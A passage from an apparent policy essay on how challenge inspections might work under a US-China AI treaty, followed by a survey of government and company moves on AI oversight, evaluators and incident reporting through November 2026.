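The target would have some protection, because it must approve the inspectors, who may pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. But a target can abuse its right of approval, as Iran did when it rejected the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. The limit on what inspectors may pass on is also weak, because the treaty's technical body must give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives. If an inspector's report to that body contained something useful about a third country's chips or intelligence service, both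 governments would get it.

Copying the voting rule for chemical inspections would remove the veto. Either power seems very unlikely to accept that for its military data centres. Fear of retaliation, which has discouraged requests for chemical inspections, would also discourage requests for AI inspections.

A quota might be easier to negotiate. Each of the two governments could have, for example, five inspections a year of any site in the other's territory, with no vote. A rival could then choose sites that the host would very much prefer to keep closed, but no more than five a year. The quota should belong to the government requesting the inspections. If a treaty without a veto instead capped the total number of inspections that a host must accept, a government friendly to the host could use up the allowance with harmless requests.

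Staffing would need a compromise as well. The chemical treaty bars nationals of the requesting and inspected countries from the inspection team. If the United States requested an inspection in China, that rule would exclude most of the people who know the hardware best, but it would also make accusations of spying harder to support.

### Where governments and companies stood in November 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical announcements, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits but do not mention inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing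 advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A challenge inspection would help little here. An inspector in a command post could see that a person has a button to press, but not whether they would have time to think before pressing it in a war.

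Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His party lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, has called for pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence, but one member's statement does not show what the new majority will support.

Days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). To enforce the rules, American officials will need to know who is using which chips abroad, which is much of what a treaty's register would record. But Beijing sees the rules as part of a campaign to hold China back, and may see a register the same way.

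Companies have gone further than governments in letting outsiders in, but they set the terms themselves. In September Amodei called for slower development and pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, an idea that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon endorsed. On 29 September executives of six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

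Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A treaty body would at least avoid that conflict of interest, since governments would pay for it.

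In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). A former colleague wrote that staff were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Inspectors who relied on insiders to tell them where to look would face the same reluctance to talk, and a government could punish a leak far more severely than a company can.

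The planned US-China AI incident channel may be the most useful step so far toward inspections, though that isn't its purpose. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and probably assign technical staff. Washington and Beijing would therefore be negotiating a small duty to declare incidents before either had to admit inspectors.
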